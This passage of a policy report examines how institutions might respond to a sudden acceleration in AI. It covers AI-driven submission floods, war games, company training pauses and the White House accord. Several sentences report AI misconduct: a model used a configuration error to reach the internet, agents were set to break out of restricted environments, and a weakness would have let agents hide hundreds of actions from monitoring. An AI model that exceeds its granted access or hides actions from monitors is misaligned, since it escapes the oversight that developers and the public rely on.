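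Hiring offices already have this problem. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. A weak job market probably explains part of the increase.

The clearest example of a government agency responding is the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. In 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year after noticing that some were submitting very large numbers, possibly with the help of AI. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit affected few scientists, because most had never submitted more than six applications in a year.

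*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that scientists who used language models produced about 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. It also found that complex writing, once a sign of stronger work, had become a sign of weaker work among papers written with AI. Journal editors who used good prose as a rough guide to quality have therefore lost a quick way to sort papers.

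Reviewers use AI too. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes and the company has an interest in the result, but if the figure is roughly right, human review at the conference shrank while submissions grew.

The main problem AI has caused for courts so far is false material, and growth in the number of filings has not been proven. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions worldwide in which a court dealt with invented citations or other AI errors. A judge or opposing lawyer has to spend time searching for each invented case.

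In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data between computers, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real flaw.

Officials may also blame AI for overload that it did not cause. In September 2025 an Australian minister defended a bill to charge for freedom of information requests and ban anonymous ones, saying that AI bots had generated many requests. Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) checked the public documents of the agency that had supposedly received hundreds of these requests and found that they contradicted the claim. A government could use a supposed surge in AI submissions to justify making itself harder to question.

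None of these institutions has collapsed, and a 45 per cent rise is far smaller than a tenfold one. A jump in AI capability could make the problem much worse, because one person with AI agents could file thousands of plausible applications, complaints or lawsuits while the number of judges stayed the same. Caps and fees are quick to introduce, but a court cannot limit people to six complaints a year without denying some of them justice. Institutions could instead use AI to read the submissions, but people would then write them to suit the AI.

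### Rehearsing a sudden advance

Governments can look for their slowest steps by running war games. Players take the roles of officials or company leaders and decide how to respond to a crisis, while a facilitator works out what happens next.

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players lead governments and AI companies through years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes patterns from 43 games over four years. Races between the players made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Computer security was repeatedly critical, and an unexpected crisis could completely change the course of a game.

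The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises and used them to write its scenario, *AI 2027*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Cyber Surprise Scenario* (Smith, Hage and colleagues, March 2026) describes an exercise RAND ran on a surprise in computer security. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they recommend that countries simulate an intelligence explosion.

A game cannot show whether a jump is likely, because its designers decide beforehand how quickly AI improves and what each action achieves. The AI Futures Project's exercises and its scenario share many assumptions, so the exercises are not independent evidence for the scenario. The lessons from Intelligence Rising come from the people who ran it, and nobody has tested whether its players would behave the same way with real power and consequences.

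Games also test some parts of response time better than others. Players receive a briefing at the start, whereas OpenAI's warning lay unread in an inbox for a day and a half. Players can also announce a new policy in one sentence, without waiting for standards, staff or a start date. A game can show that two departments both think they are in charge, but it is a much weaker test of how long either would take to notice a problem or carry out a decision.

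### Catastrophe through chaos

Even if each institution responded sensibly, their combined effect could be bad. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes how this might happen. It is a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

In the essay, the step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other. Their systems behave well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligent one safe. Small accidents are common, but none seems serious enough to justify stopping. War, misuse, a seizure of power and AI beyond anyone's control become serious possibilities at about the same time. Everyone makes a defensible choice under pressure and blames somebody else for forcing it. Eventually one of the dangers causes an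 irreversible disaster.

A company might keep its best model secret because releasing it would be dangerous. A foreign government might then take the secrecy as a sign of a breakthrough and remove the safety checks from its own project to save time. When the company learns of this, it might cancel a planned delay to avoid falling behind. Neither side has acted absurdly, but both projects are now less safe than either side wanted.

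Haste is riskier when several decisions all have to go right. In a hypothetical example, five institutions each face one critical decision. If each has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, independently of the others, there is a 23 per cent chance of at least one serious mistake. If haste raises each institution's risk to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one rises to 67 per cent. In reality, a mistake by one institution could make mistakes by the others more likely.

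The essay is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because almost any disaster would fit it. It concedes that nobody can tell in advance which danger would come first, and it presents its story as the most typical route to catastrophe, not the most likely future. It also called a voluntary pause by any company extremely unlikely, but in 2026 two of the leading companies did pause, at least briefly.

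### Whether AI can speed up institutions

AI could shorten response times too. When OpenAI paused training in September, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had repaired before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed this as well, but the two organisations had not verified the repair.

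AI would help a government most with searching records, comparing evidence and drafting rules. Suppose a new regulation takes six months of research and writing, two months of public comment and four months of negotiation. If AI did the research and writing in a tenth of the time, the total would fall from twelve months to about six and a half. The negotiation would not get shorter, because the people negotiating would still need to understand the rule and trust one another. The whole process would be almost twice as fast, which would not keep up with AI progress that had become ten times as fast.

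Agencies would also need permission to use good AI before the emergency began. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out now how to use AI safely in policymaking. Forethought wants them to remove rules that make it unnecessarily hard for officials to use advanced AI, and to get tools for negotiation and advice into wide use before an intelligence explosion. An agency that waited would have to test and buy software while handling the crisis, and might depend for advice on a model from the company it was supposed to regulate.

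### Whether developers will slow down

If institutions cannot move faster, AI companies could give them more time by slowing development. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

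On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to improve the next model's security and alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

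The delay is at least six weeks, about half as long as Australia waited to hear about the Medicare portal. That is long enough to repair software and retrain some staff, but much too short to pass a law or set up an inspectorate.

Anthropic's other measure could matter more in a jump. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. The wait makes little difference today, because it adds only about 15 per cent to a three-month training run. But it sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, which, according to Ord's analysis, limits how fast progress can become. With a 14-day wait, a company could complete no more than 26 rounds a year. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei suggests that a law should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would allow no more than four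 to six rounds a year.

A company could still do a lot during the wait by using its previous model. Anthropic's rule also binds only Anthropic, which can drop it at any time. If a rival is four months behind, a six-week delay uses up about a third of the lead. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit on the same day. They want to cap how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the cap as companies show they can control each new level. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman do not say what role the government should play or what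 would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Slowing down also faces legal and commercial obstacles. A court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry should slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Critics suspect the AI companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors, and a slower race might also save those companies money. These interests make it unwise to rely on companies to decide how much time to allow, though they don't settle whether more time would make the public safer.

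The pauses show that AI companies can stop some of their work within days, much faster than a legislature could order them to. The pauses do not yet show that a company would stop for a year, or that it would stop at all if it believed a rival was about to overtake it.

### The White House accord after two months

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

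On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the two sides met to set the main dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these dates, the minimum standards will be in place about four months after the signing. That would be much faster than any of the AI laws in the table, but a company that missed a date would face no legal penalty.

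Much also depends on who the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace that auditor.

As of early December, the accord has produced a timetable but no published audit. The deadlines in the next two months will be its first real test.

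### What has to be ready beforehand

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Forethought adds that governments cannot leave all such problems to a future superintelligence, because some will arise before it exists. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may also be possible only before anyone knows who will end up with the most.

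Governments would need regular information from inside AI companies to notice a jump. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how spending is split between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. The reports would also cover incidents with internal systems. They would help officials recognise an acceleration and, over time, estimate the returns to research effort more accurately.

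A legislature could decide faster in an emergency if it settled the difficult questions beforehand. Chan and colleagues propose considering safety conditions that a company must meet before continuing, or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. For instance, a law could require an independent evaluation once AI does more than a fixed share of a company's research. Officials would then only have to establish whether the company had passed that threshold. The threshold might still be wrong, so the law would need a quick way to change it.

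Forethought also recommends raising awareness now, so that leaders understand the situation faster when they have to act, and getting responsible, accountable people into the most powerful positions. This is sensible but hard to measure, and a single election can undo it.

Institutions need practical arrangements to carry out a decision. Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on procedures with data-centre operators and AI companies, including a way to pause particular AI research jobs. They also want emergency plans for large job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. These plans would have to name the people responsible, since even the Medicare warning went to a public inbox.

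Forethought's list is broader. It includes keeping data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, which has to start early because it would take years. It also includes designing institutions for the rights of digital beings and property in space. These may become important, but an official with a small budget could reasonably put incident reporting and emergency payments first.

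Preparations that serve many purposes are the safest choice, because nobody knows which problem will come first. Bank details that the American tax agency had collected for other purposes turned out to be the fastest way to help people in a pandemic. A list of emergency contacts, a tested way to pay everyone and the legal power to inspect a laboratory would also be useful in several kinds of crisis.

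Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress set the extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits to expire in July 2020 unless lawmakers voted to extend it. A law that let officials pause AI research could be written to expire in the same way.
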